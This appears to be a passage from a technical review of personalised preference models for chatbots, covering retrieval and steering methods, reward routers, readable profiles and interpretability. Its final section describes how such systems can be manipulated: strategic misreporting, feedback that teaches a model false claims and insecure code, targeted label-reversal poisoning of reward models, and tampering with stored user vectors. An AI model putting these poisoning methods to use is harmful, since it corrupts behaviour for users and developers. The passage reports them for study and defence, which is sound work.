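These gains are large for PRISM, but the test was small. Each run used 10 users with about 20 comparisons each and held out a fifth of the comparisons, which leaves roughly 40 test choices, each worth 2.5 points of accuracy. Across three runs with different users, Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of about a point or less for EXACT, although chance alone would usually produce differences of several points. They also split the comparisons into training and test sets at random, and PRISM often has several comparisons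 for the same prompt. For a test question, EXACT could therefore retrieve attributes fitted to the same question in the training data, which is much easier than finding a similar question.

A version of EXACT with one fixed set of attributes per user did worse with all three models. This suggests that retrieval contributes to the gain, though repeated prompts would favour retrieval in this comparison too.

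*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to steering vectors. For each past question, it runs the model twice on the user's recorded response, once with relevant history from that user and once with history from other people. The difference in activations becomes the steering vector for that question. When Ana asks something new, the system retrieves the vectors from her most similar past questions and averages them, so her work questions needn't affect her gardening answers.

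Du and colleagues tested the method on 200 users of each dataset. Two tasks were to write news headlines and abstracts in the style of a particular author, scored by the share of words in common with the real text. The other was to choose the right web function for a user's request, scored by accuracy. Every method in this table also had examples from the user's history in the prompt:

| | Headlines | Abstracts | Web functions |
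|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.7 | 37.7 | 84.2 |
| Best earlier steering method | 17.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| FleetPilot, steering after a whole layer | 17.4 | 39.5 | 84.6 |
| FleetPilot, steering at two points within a layer | 18.2 | 39.9 | 85.7 |

The full method did best, but by a small margin. When it steered after a whole layer, as steering methods commonly do, it did about as well as the best earlier methods, which don't choose new vectors for each question. The advantage therefore seems to come more from where FleetPilot adds the vectors than from matching them to the question. These tasks may also require little matching, since a journalist's headlines probably vary less in style than Ana's questions about work and gardening.

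### Predicting the weights from the prompt

A network can also learn which preferences matter for a given prompt. Shen and colleagues' MiCRo trains several reward functions, called heads, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A second network, the router, reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight f_k(x). The predicted chance of preferring A to B is

Σ f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)).

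Each head makes a Bradley–Terry prediction, and the model averages the predictions using the router's weights. During training, a penalty pushes the router towards equal weights, which stops one head from dominating. This might help one head learn a minority taste, but the penalty doesn't distinguish a minority taste from noise.

The router then learns from a few examples that pair a prompt with a description of what the user wants. For each example, it multiplies each head's current weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ controls how fast the router learns, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two heads start with equal weights and Ana picks a short answer to a work question. If one head gave that choice a probability of 88% and the other 12%, then at τ = 1 their new weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The router trains towards these values, so it can apply what it learns to other work questions.

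Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on RPR, a dataset that states a criterion for each comparison, such as clarity, humour or scientific rigour. These are the average accuracies on RPR after training the heads on different data:

| Training data | Single reward | Fixed mixture of heads | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

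Adapting the weights to the context scored two to four points higher than a fixed mixture. With the largest training set, Preference-700K, MiCRo was only about one point better than a single reward. The router also received an unusually clear description of the context, because the prompt stated the criterion for judging the answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often don't state their intentions. If Ana only asks about tomatoes, her prompt gives the router no such criterion.

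*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) predicts weights for named objectives from the prompt alone. Its training targets come from answers that people preferred. A separate reward model for each objective scores every answer, and the method converts the scores into weights that add up to one. With a conversion temperature of 1, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty become weights of 73% and 27%.

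This conversion may not recover what people cared about. If both answers to Ana's question were honest and she chose the shorter one, honesty could still get a high weight, because the method uses only the score of the preferred answer. A reward model that gives high scores to everything would also get a high weight for every prompt.

The paper's theorem compares fixed weights with weights that vary by prompt. Under its assumptions, the loss from using fixed weights is at least proportional to the average squared distance between those weights and the ideal ones for each prompt. Suppose 70% of Ana's prompts are about work and 30% are about gardening, and her ideal weights on brevity and detail are (1, 0) for work and (0, 1) for gardening. The best fixed weights are then (0.7, 0.3), and the average squared distance is 0.42. Training can't remove this difference. For weights that vary by prompt,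 the paper also gives a lower bound on the loss, which approaches zero as the training data grows. But the loss itself may not approach zero, so the theorem as printed doesn't prove that varying the weights is better.

In experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing equal weights with predicted ones raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality, from 41.4% to 47.3%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the rate rose from 44.2% to 63.5%, but equal weights were a weak baseline there, since ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward reached 55.3%. Liu and colleagues' results show that different prompts benefit from different priorities. However, their network gets no information about the user, so Ana and Ben would get the same weights for the same question. Giving them different weights would require a network that also takes the user's vector as input.

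### Preferences that change over time

A person's wishes can also change while the questions stay the same. Suppose a system has 200 of Ana's old choices and 20 made since she started wanting more detailed answers. If every choice counts equally, the new ones make up 9% of the evidence. Multiplying the weight of all past choices by 0.95 each time she makes another raises the new choices' share to 64%. But the vector then rests on the equivalent of about 20 choices, which makes her lasting preferences harder to estimate. Gradual forgetting also works poorly for temporary wishes. If Ana wants travel tips until her holiday ends, her vector will keep favouring them afterwards until she has made enough new choices.

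Updating vectors can also disturb what a model has already learned. Lyu and colleagues divided their users into ten groups and changed one group's preferences at a time, training PrefMoE only on the new data. After ten updates, PrefMoE's overall accuracy fell from 67.5% to 60.7%. A competing method fell less, from 54.1% to 49.6%, but was still less accurate than PrefMoE.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) is a benchmark that separates lasting preferences from short-term intentions. An interest in a hobby may last, while interests connected with a trip, a purchase or a medical appointment can expire. The benchmark covers 200 users and more than a million interactions with social media posts over 30 days. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to infer preferences from these interactions and write matching chatbot conversations, messages and calendar entries.

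The benchmark requires much more evidence for a lasting preference than for a short-term intention. Each explicit action supporting a preference, such as a like, counts as one point, and each implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intention needs only 3. A personalised system must also balance speed against accuracy. If it waits for strong evidence, Ana's holiday may be over before it reacts, but if it reacts to three clicks, it will often be wrong.

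Two tasks test whether a system tracks changes in a user's preferences and short-term intentions. In one, the system answers a question after a preference has changed or an intention has expired. In the other, it ranks posts before and after an intention's expiry date, so it must use the intention until that date and then stop. The system can see only events that happened before the question. A separate check fails any answer that relies on a preference the user has since dropped or contradicted.

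Jiang and colleagues report that current AI agents solve only a limited part of the benchmark, and that ranking posts is among the hardest tasks. Adding a memory module made agents more efficient, but it made some models more likely to bring up personal details unnecessarily and others less likely. When agents repeatedly compressed a long history into a text summary, they tended to lose information from the middle. The experiments didn't include preference vectors, which compress a history much further. A vector also has no natural place to record when a preference expires, so a system would have to store temporary preferences separately.

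The benchmark's users may change their minds in unrealistic ways. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's history from the pool. When a user seems to lose interest in a topic, the history could therefore have switched from one person's activity to another's.

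## Reading, explaining and editing the vector

Suppose Ana's chatbot showed her the vector it uses for her, and the fourth of its eight entries was 0.7. She would need a name for that entry, such as "conciseness", to make sense of it. The name would also have to be accurate, meaning that a higher value makes the system favour concise answers. If the entry was wrong about her, changing it would have to change the answers she gets. A vector can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. Researchers have given vectors names that describe them poorly, and in one experiment editing a readable profile did not change a system's recommendations.

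Another training run can mix the basis functions differently, so Eldagla and colleagues try to name whole directions in the embedding space, such as the population direction, rather than single entries.

### Comparing a direction with named concepts

Researchers can name a direction by comparing it with a concept vector, which they compute much like a steering vector. For a confidence vector, a language model writes pairs of answers, one confident and one hesitant, and researchers take the difference between the average embeddings of the two kinds. The cosine between this vector and the direction measures how closely they align, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

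Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 550 such pairs for eleven concepts, and compared the results with the population direction of 941 Community Alignment annotators. Seven of the concepts aligned with that direction more closely than chance would explain. Confidence had the highest cosine, at 0.08, followed by helpfulness, fluency and diversity at about 0.06.

Such small values can pass a significance test because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosines are typically about 1/64, or 0.016, and about 95% fall within 0.03 of zero. The squared cosine gives the share of a direction's squared length that lies along a concept, which is 0.6% for the concept of confidence. If the seven concept directions were perpendicular to one another, together they would account for about 2%. Even if people in this dataset do like confident answers, that leaves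 nearly all of the direction unexplained.

### When two models write the examples

The concept vectors also depend on which language model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical prompts for six of the concepts and compared the vectors that resulted:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors | Cosine with the population direction |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | −0.02 |
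| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | −0.25 | −0.04 |

The average agreement was 0.67. For repetition, the vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions, even though both models' examples looked correct to the researchers. A shortage of examples can't explain the disagreement, because when the researchers split one model's examples in half and computed a vector from each half, the two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.85 for every concept.

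This is a problem for the labels because a direction can align slightly with one concept vector and not at all with another similar one. If two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.67, the second is 0.67 times the first plus 0.74 times a direction perpendicular to it. If the population direction has a cosine of 0.08 with the first vector, a cosine of just −0.07 with the perpendicular direction would reduce its alignment with the second to zero. Canceling an alignment of 0.5 would take a cosine of about −0.45. The pretrained reward model's own scoring direction had alignments of 0.25 to 0.49 with most of the concepts, so labels for that direction are more reliable.

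Using the second model's vectors had a limited effect in practice. The concepts kept the same order, but diversity no longer scored above chance. The label for repetition is the least trustworthy, because its negative alignment suggests that people dislike repetition, but the other model's vector could suggest the opposite. Eldagla and colleagues recommend either naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging the vectors from several models.

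Cosines can also be low for directions that score answers similarly. The researchers fitted population directions to two separate halves of the annotators. These directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen when answers vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and answers differ widely in the first but hardly at all in the second. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but they rank answers almost identically. A label based on cosines could therefore change with the sample of users even when the system behaves the same way.

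It is safer to test a label on actual choices where possible. For length, Eldagla and colleagues just counted words, and found that the word count predicted 50.8% of held-out choices, barely better than a coin toss. (As with Ana and Ben, opposite preferences could be cancelling out.)

### Splitting a direction into features

Concept vectors can detect only the concepts that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds its own list. It rewrites a model's activations x as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

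z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec then rebuilds the activations x from the remaining features, and training makes this copy, x̂, as close to x as possible. Because each text can use only a few features, researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

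In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this to reward models trained on safety data, with 16,384 features and K = 64. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each one was to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time, though both could still misjudge what a feature does. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm. By the paper's formula, the feature's score of +0.59 means it was more active in the chosen answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. Unless the published score leaves out a minus sign, the feature may track any mention of a harmful subject, including in refusals.

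The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened a language model's predictions. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

They trace this to a few extremely large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from one feature, or from many partly aligned features whose other components cancel out, and each run finds a different set. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important. Setting the dominant direction aside during training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that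 recurred across runs to 73% to 99.5%, but only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred.

Eldagla and colleagues probably avoided most of this problem, because the large activations in Llama-3.1-8B, their reward model's base, occur mainly at the first token, and they used the last. But their feature lists still need careful reading, since two nearly separate lists can describe reward models that mostly agree. The population direction shared only one of its top 50 features with the pretrained scoring direction on PRISM, and two on Community Alignment, but the two directions ranked answers fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.75.

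*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the unstable features together span much the same space in every run. Basis reward functions have the same property. A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the feature is meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which random features did as well as trained ones on automated tests of interpretability.

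### Testing whether a name predicts behaviour

A better test is to change the weight on a named component and see whether the model's preferences change as its name suggests. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, did this with reward models like Shen and colleagues' MiCRo, in which a router weights several reward functions according to the prompt. They added three terms to the training loss. One pushes the router to rely on few functions per prompt, another makes it use all of them across the dataset, and the third penalises functions that make similar judgments.

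A language model then described each function based on the 20 prompts for which the router gave it the most weight. To check each description, another model judged which of 200 new prompts fitted it, and the researchers correlated those judgments with the router's weights. Their method's descriptions fit best, though only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for MiCRo and 0.09 and 0.21 for two reward models based on sparse autoencoders.

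For the behavioural test, the researchers used data with known criteria, such as clarity or creativity, and hid the criterion from the model. Putting all the weight on the matching function corrected more than 60% of the choices the model otherwise got wrong. Raising the weight of a random function also changed many choices, but the matching function did better, so the names are somewhat informative. The separation also helped with personalisation. After 50 examples of a new preference, accuracy rose by 26 points to 72%, while the same model without the extra terms gained 10 points and reached 53%. However, accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell by one to three points.

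However, most of these descriptions only name a situation. One function is labelled "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Ana could tell from this label when the function applies, but not whether it favours short or long solutions.

### From Weights to Words

Instead of learning a direction and then looking for its name, a system can start with the names. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do this in five stages:

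1. The system samples pairs of options, from nearly identical ones to very different ones.
2. A language model writes reasons why somebody might choose each option.
3. It groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, and gives each one a name and a description of its two ends.
4. It judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
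5. A linear regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

Ana's preference vector is then her list of weights on these directions, and every entry has a name from the start. For chatbot answers, the directions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. Because the same model, Qwen3-32B, generated the names and judged the options, Eldagla and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the process with a second model.

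After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer about three dimensions, such as "You like humour". In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In the other, the person picks one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averages these responses into a vector θ̄, then fits the final weights θ by minimising

prediction loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

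The last term pulls the weights towards the person's own corrections, and μ sets how strongly. The corrections therefore count as evidence that enough contrary choices can outweigh. Suppose the system infers a conciseness value of 1 four times, and Ana keeps three of the inferences and removes one. A removal counts as 0, so her conciseness entry in θ̄ is 0.75 before rescaling. She can tell the system that conciseness didn't matter to a choice, but she needs the version with five levels to tell it that she prefers wordy answers.

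Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. The table shows the change in held-out accuracy in percentage points, and how much people preferred the new summary of their tastes on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the new version:

| | Dilemmas: accuracy | Dilemmas: summary | Films: accuracy | Films: summary |
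|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random ones | +8.1 | – | +6.8 | – |
| Keeping or removing inferences, compared with no edits | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Choosing a level, compared with no edits | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Random dimensions are an easy baseline to beat. A harder one is ten unnamed directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible, which did slightly worse than the named dimensions on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Readable names therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though developers often assume they will. Editing the vector helped most when the system had seen few of the person's choices.

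In the film results, people who kept or removed inferences clearly preferred the summary that used their edits, yet the edits did not improve predictions. The comparison isn't exact, because participants saw summaries made with the original settings, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned afterwards. But it makes sense that people would like a description they had just helped to write. A developer who judged a profile only by whether users approved of it could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it worked.

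The evidence also doesn't extend to chatbots. The named dimensions captured 47% to 58% of the variation that the best unnamed directions could for films, dilemmas and wines, but only 14% for chatbot answers. No participants tested the chatbot version.

### Written profiles instead of vectors

To let Ana read her profile, a system can describe her in words instead of numbers. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, July 2025) introduced PLUS, which replaces VPL's encoder with a language model that writes a summary of the user's past choices. The reward model reads this summary along with each answer. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser to write summaries that help the reward model predict the user's next choice, while the reward model trains on the new summaries.

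This training changes what the summaries contain. On the data about pets, the untrained summariser wrote that a user appreciated affectionate and playful animals, which fits dog lovers and cat lovers alike. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to read about cats and not dogs. Accuracy improved too:

| | Pets, new kinds of user | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | PRISM |
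|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward | 49.5% | 58.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| VPL | 44.8% | 58.4% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
| Summaries without training | 85.8% | 59.9% | 56.4% | 61.3% |
| PLUS | 93.7% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 62.9% |

The "new kinds of user" preferred rabbits or birds, while everyone in the training data had preferred cats or dogs. This result is the strongest argument for using text instead of a vector. A vector trained to separate cat lovers from dog lovers has no obvious way to represent someone who loves rabbits, whereas a language model has already been trained on the word. The PRISM result is less impressive, because each method was run only once and PLUS scored only about a point higher than Distributional Preference Learning (61.8%), which gives every user the same reward but also models how much people vary.

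Unlike an encoder's vector, a text summary can also work with a model that wasn't trained to use it. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o, its accuracy on PRISM's controversial questions rose from 52% to 73% with no further training. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only from 69% to 72%, and it didn't improve for new users.

SynthesizeMe, from June 2025, doesn't train the summariser's parameters at all. A language model guesses why a user made each choice, and the system keeps only the explanations that led to a correct prediction. From these it writes a persona, and it then adds a few of the user's most informative past choices. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* reports the following accuracies:

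| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on the same sources | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |

Text beat both vector methods on Chatbot Arena, where the margins of error are four to six points, but lost to VPL on PRISM. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user beat all of them, though it was trained on far more data. Adding personas didn't improve it. These results don't show that either text or vectors generally predict people's preferences better.

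The choice may therefore depend on what each format can express. Ana could write "short answers about work, detailed ones about gardening" in a sentence, while a vector would need separate entries for the two topics. But text is vague about amounts. "Prefers concise answers" doesn't specify how much accuracy she would give up for brevity, and two models may respond to it differently. A vector specifies that trade-off exactly and takes almost no space in the prompt. It can also record tastes that Ana has never put into words, as long as her choices reveal them.

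### When the readable text doesn't drive the output

A profile can be readable but contain little that is specific to its owner. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI model, and SynthesizeMe used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona matched its owner's statement. With the largest model, 56% of personas matched, but so did about 47% of personas paired with a random person's statement. Much of the personas' text apparently describes what nearly anyone would want.

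The improvement in predictions also did not always come from the readable part, the persona. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, personas alone lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets, while past choices alone raised it from 57% to 62% on Chatbot Arena and from 54% to 58% on PRISM. If Ana edited her persona in that system, she would be editing the part that contributed least to accuracy. Personas did help the 8-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, so their effect varies with the model.

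Editing a user's profile can have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a film recommender that predicts a user's ratings from a written profile. They changed a profile from liking romantic comedies to liking crime thrillers. Predicted ratings rose by 0.09 for crime films, 0.07 for action and 0.06 for romance, differences small enough to be chance. The crime films moved up an average of four places in a ranking of 330 films.

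The researchers then changed the model's activations directly by adding the difference between crime and romance profiles. A probe that predicts the user's favourite genre from the activations went from giving crime a 6% chance to giving it 100%, but the crime films' average rank in the model's recommendations moved by no more than 0.2 places.

The likely cause is the training objective. A model trained to predict ratings can lower its error by inferring from a profile that the user rates everything generously, without learning which films suit that user. When Mamie and van den Bergh hid one film that each user had liked among 99 others, the recommender ranked it little better than chance. PLUS should be less prone to this failure, because a Bradley–Terry prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. But PLUS rewards its summariser for helping the reward model,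 not for being clear to Ana. The two models could come to use a phrase in a way that differs from its meaning to a human reader. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit the summaries, but did not test this.

Checking a profile against the user's history also doesn't show whether the profile affects the model's output, because a claim can be true and still have no effect. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) audited 1,288 claims from 50 written profiles and found that the users' own posts supported 88% of them. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which people's sense of how well a profile represented them was only weakly related to how well it worked.

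One response is to compute the vector from the text. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a written profile to be useful both to a language model that reads it and to a recommender that uses the profile's embedding. If the embedding is the recommender's only information about the user, an edit to the text can affect the recommendations only by changing the embedding.

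### What companies let users see and edit

Chatbot companies usually rely on text about the user, and the SynthesizeMe researchers imitated ChatGPT's memory with a running list of written notes. Meta has published a much more detailed account of a system that people can edit, but that system recommends posts and videos. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes how Instagram and Facebook infer a list of interests from a user's activity, display some of them in plain language, and let the user add or suppress entries. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate.

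Edits count for more in Meta's system than in *From Weights to Words*, because Meta stores them separately from the inferred interests and lets them override later inferences until the user changes them. To test whether edits have an effect, Guo and colleagues switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users and measured how often people who added an interest saw a matching video later the same day. That rate fell by 8.7 percentage points without the ranking boost for new interests, by a further 11.1 without reserved places near the top of the feed, and by another 13.7 without a dedicated search for matching videos.

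The system therefore needed a lot of extra engineering before a preference expressed in words reliably changed what people saw. The displayed interests are also only a selection from a longer list, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that they reveal everything the recommender has learned. Even if Ana corrected every entry on her screen, numbers she can't see would still affect what appears in her feed.

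## How the vector can be manipulated

Others besides Ana can change the numbers that steer the chatbot's answers to her. Other users can influence these numbers through the training data they share with her, and an outsider can corrupt that data. Someone with access to the database can overwrite her vector, and the company that runs the chatbot can add its own goals.

### Users who misreport their choices

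When feedback is pooled, people can have a reason to lie. The fitted reward follows the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain under that rule by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example with five voters, the one-page answer wins if everyone is honest. Ana's group of three wants two sentences, and it can take points from the one-page answer by pretending to prefer two pages to one.

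| | Two sentences | One page | Two pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | **7** | 2 |
| Ana's group misreports | **6** | 4 | 5 |
| Ben's group also misreports | 6 | 2 | **7** |

After Ana's group lies, Ben and his ally will get the answer they like least unless they rank the two-page answer first. If they do, the two-page answer wins, although all five voters prefer the one-page answer, which would have won if everyone had voted honestly.

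In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a group of people whose choices train one shared policy. They proved that under one published method, a single person who answers strategically can, in the worst case, make the policy almost worthless to the group. In their example, that person exaggerates a preference about a quality that doesn't matter to anyone.

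Removing the incentive to lie can also leave the group worse off. By a classic theorem about voting, a rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, such a rule gives the group at most 1/k of the benefit it could have had.

They therefore propose a compromise, which estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median of each weight. If five people's weights on brevity are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average and the median are both 2. If someone at 3 pretends to be at 100, the average rises to 21.4 but the median stays at 2. The full method also allows for estimation error, and it removes most of the incentive to lie if the policy can vary each quality independently. But a median ignores how strongly a minority feels. Unlike the population direction, the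 median also depends on which basis functions a training run learned.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that other proposals pay people to be truthful. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a rule that follows one participant picked at random. Lying can't help under this rule, because a person's report is used only if that person is picked, and then it alone determines the result.

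Each user's personal vector can depend on that user's choices alone. Ana then has nobody to outvote, and lying mostly gets her answers she doesn't want. She still has a small incentive to exaggerate, because a penalty on large weights makes the system underestimate how strong her tastes are. Suppose she honestly picks the shorter answer in 15 of 20 pairs of answers whose brevity scores differ by 1. The best-fitting weight on brevity is 1.10, but PReF's penalty at β = 1 lowers it to 0.88. If she lies on one of the other five pairs and picks the shorter answer there too, the weight rises to 1.08.

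If Ana's choices also train the shared basis functions or the population average, she again has an incentive to influence others. With 1,000 users, changing her weight by 10 moves the average by only 0.01, so she would gain little for herself. Someone who wants to change other people's answers, such as a company promoting a product, has more reason to try, especially with many accounts. Eldagla and colleagues' method also gives users influence in proportion to how many comparisons they supply, so a developer might cap each user's share.

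There is evidence that one user's feedback can affect everyone when it trains a shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who gets a chatbot to produce false claims or insecure code and then upvotes those answers. After training on such feedback, the model repeated the false claims in other contexts. Hundreds of interactions were enough, and the model's general test scores barely changed. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one user of a popular chatbot would supply. But the paper cites research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If feedback changed only the sender's vector, any damage would be limited to the sender. A vector with six entries also has little capacity to store a false claim.

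### Users who choose what to reveal

Users may also hold back information because the provider's interests differ from theirs. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who decides what data to report to a learner. The learner can't check the report but accounts for the conflict of interest.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives low prices a weight between 0 and 1. If the provider knew Ana's true choices, it would set the weight to s, while Ana would want s + b because the provider earns more from expensive products. The provider knows b but not s, and considers every value of s equally likely. An exact report wouldn't be credible, because Ana would always gain by exaggerating a little. But she can credibly report whether s is below or above some cutoff t. The provider then uses the middle of the range she reports, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2.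 At the cutoff she must like these two equally, so her ideal weight lies halfway between them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the provider uses a weight of 0.15 or 0.65. A smaller conflict allows finer reports, with up to seven ranges when b is 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, no cutoff works, so nothing Ana reports will influence the provider.

When a person reports several qualities, she needs to be vague only about those where the interests conflict. She can report her taste for formality exactly and be vague only about her attitude to prices, as long as one doesn't help predict the other.

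Aryal and colleagues tested their strategy on credit, census, school-admission and loan data. On average, it did better than a report that the learner ignores, but that is a weak baseline, and seven of the eight average gains were smaller than the variation between trials. The tests didn't involve chatbots, and a chatbot that learns from everything Ana types would give her little control over what she reports.

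### Outsiders who corrupt the training data

An outsider who can alter the stored comparisons can do targeted damage with few changes, a kind of attack called data poisoning. Shi and colleagues, who developed SAFER, used their sparse autoencoder to find the pairs that most strongly teach a reward model to prefer safe answers. They then reversed the labels on the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. These are the scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

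| Labels reversed | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 0.5%, targeted | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5%, targeted | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the labels on about 510 of the dataset's roughly 102,000 pairs lowered safety by eight or nine points. A developer who checked only the chat score would have noticed nothing. Reversing ten times as many labels at random hardly affected safety. VPL's tolerance of random reversals in a quarter of a user's choices therefore doesn't show that it would survive a targeted attack. However, the attacker in this experiment needs a lot of access, including the ability to read and change labels throughout the dataset.

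The same ranking can help clean data. When Shi and colleagues discarded the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest for safety, the safety scores rose to 94.2 and 96.5. They cleaned the original data rather than a poisoned copy, so we don't know whether this would undo an attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead calculates an upper limit on the damage an adaptive attacker can do. One of its tests uses a reward that is linear in a fixed embedding, the same form as a LoRe user's reward.

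No published study seems to have tested poisoning on a personalised reward model. The effects would probably depend on where the false data enters. Corrupting the shared basis functions could harm every user, including people who join later, but the attacker would need enough false data to outweigh a large dataset. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen behaviour. For ordinary RLHF, the bounds depend partly on the existing data and on how far the chosen behaviour is from the model's original behaviour.

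The choices behind a single user's vector are much easier to outweigh. If Ana has picked the short answer in 20 similar pairs, 21 false choices of the long answer would reverse her weight on brevity. Only Ana would be harmed, but a test that averages over users would be unlikely to detect the change.

An attacker may be able to manipulate the vector without tampering with a person's record. In *The Like Trap* (2026), outsiders publish posts on a platform that recommends content similar to what each user has liked. The posts gradually lead users from one kind of content to another in five stages. In a run where GPT-5.4-nano played the users, posts from the last stage appeared mainly after 100 rounds. The platform's records were accurate, because the simulated users had liked the posts. This is the closest existing test of an attack on a personal profile, though real people may be harder to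 lead than language models.

### Tampering with a stored vector

Someone who can edit the database can change Ana's vector directly, without submitting false comparisons. Reversing the sign of every entry reverses every ranking the system makes for her. Eldagla and colleagues saw the same effect by accident in the rare fits where a user's only weight came out negative. An attacker could also make a subtler change, such as raising the weight on flattery, which would be hard to notice in an unlabelled list of numbers.

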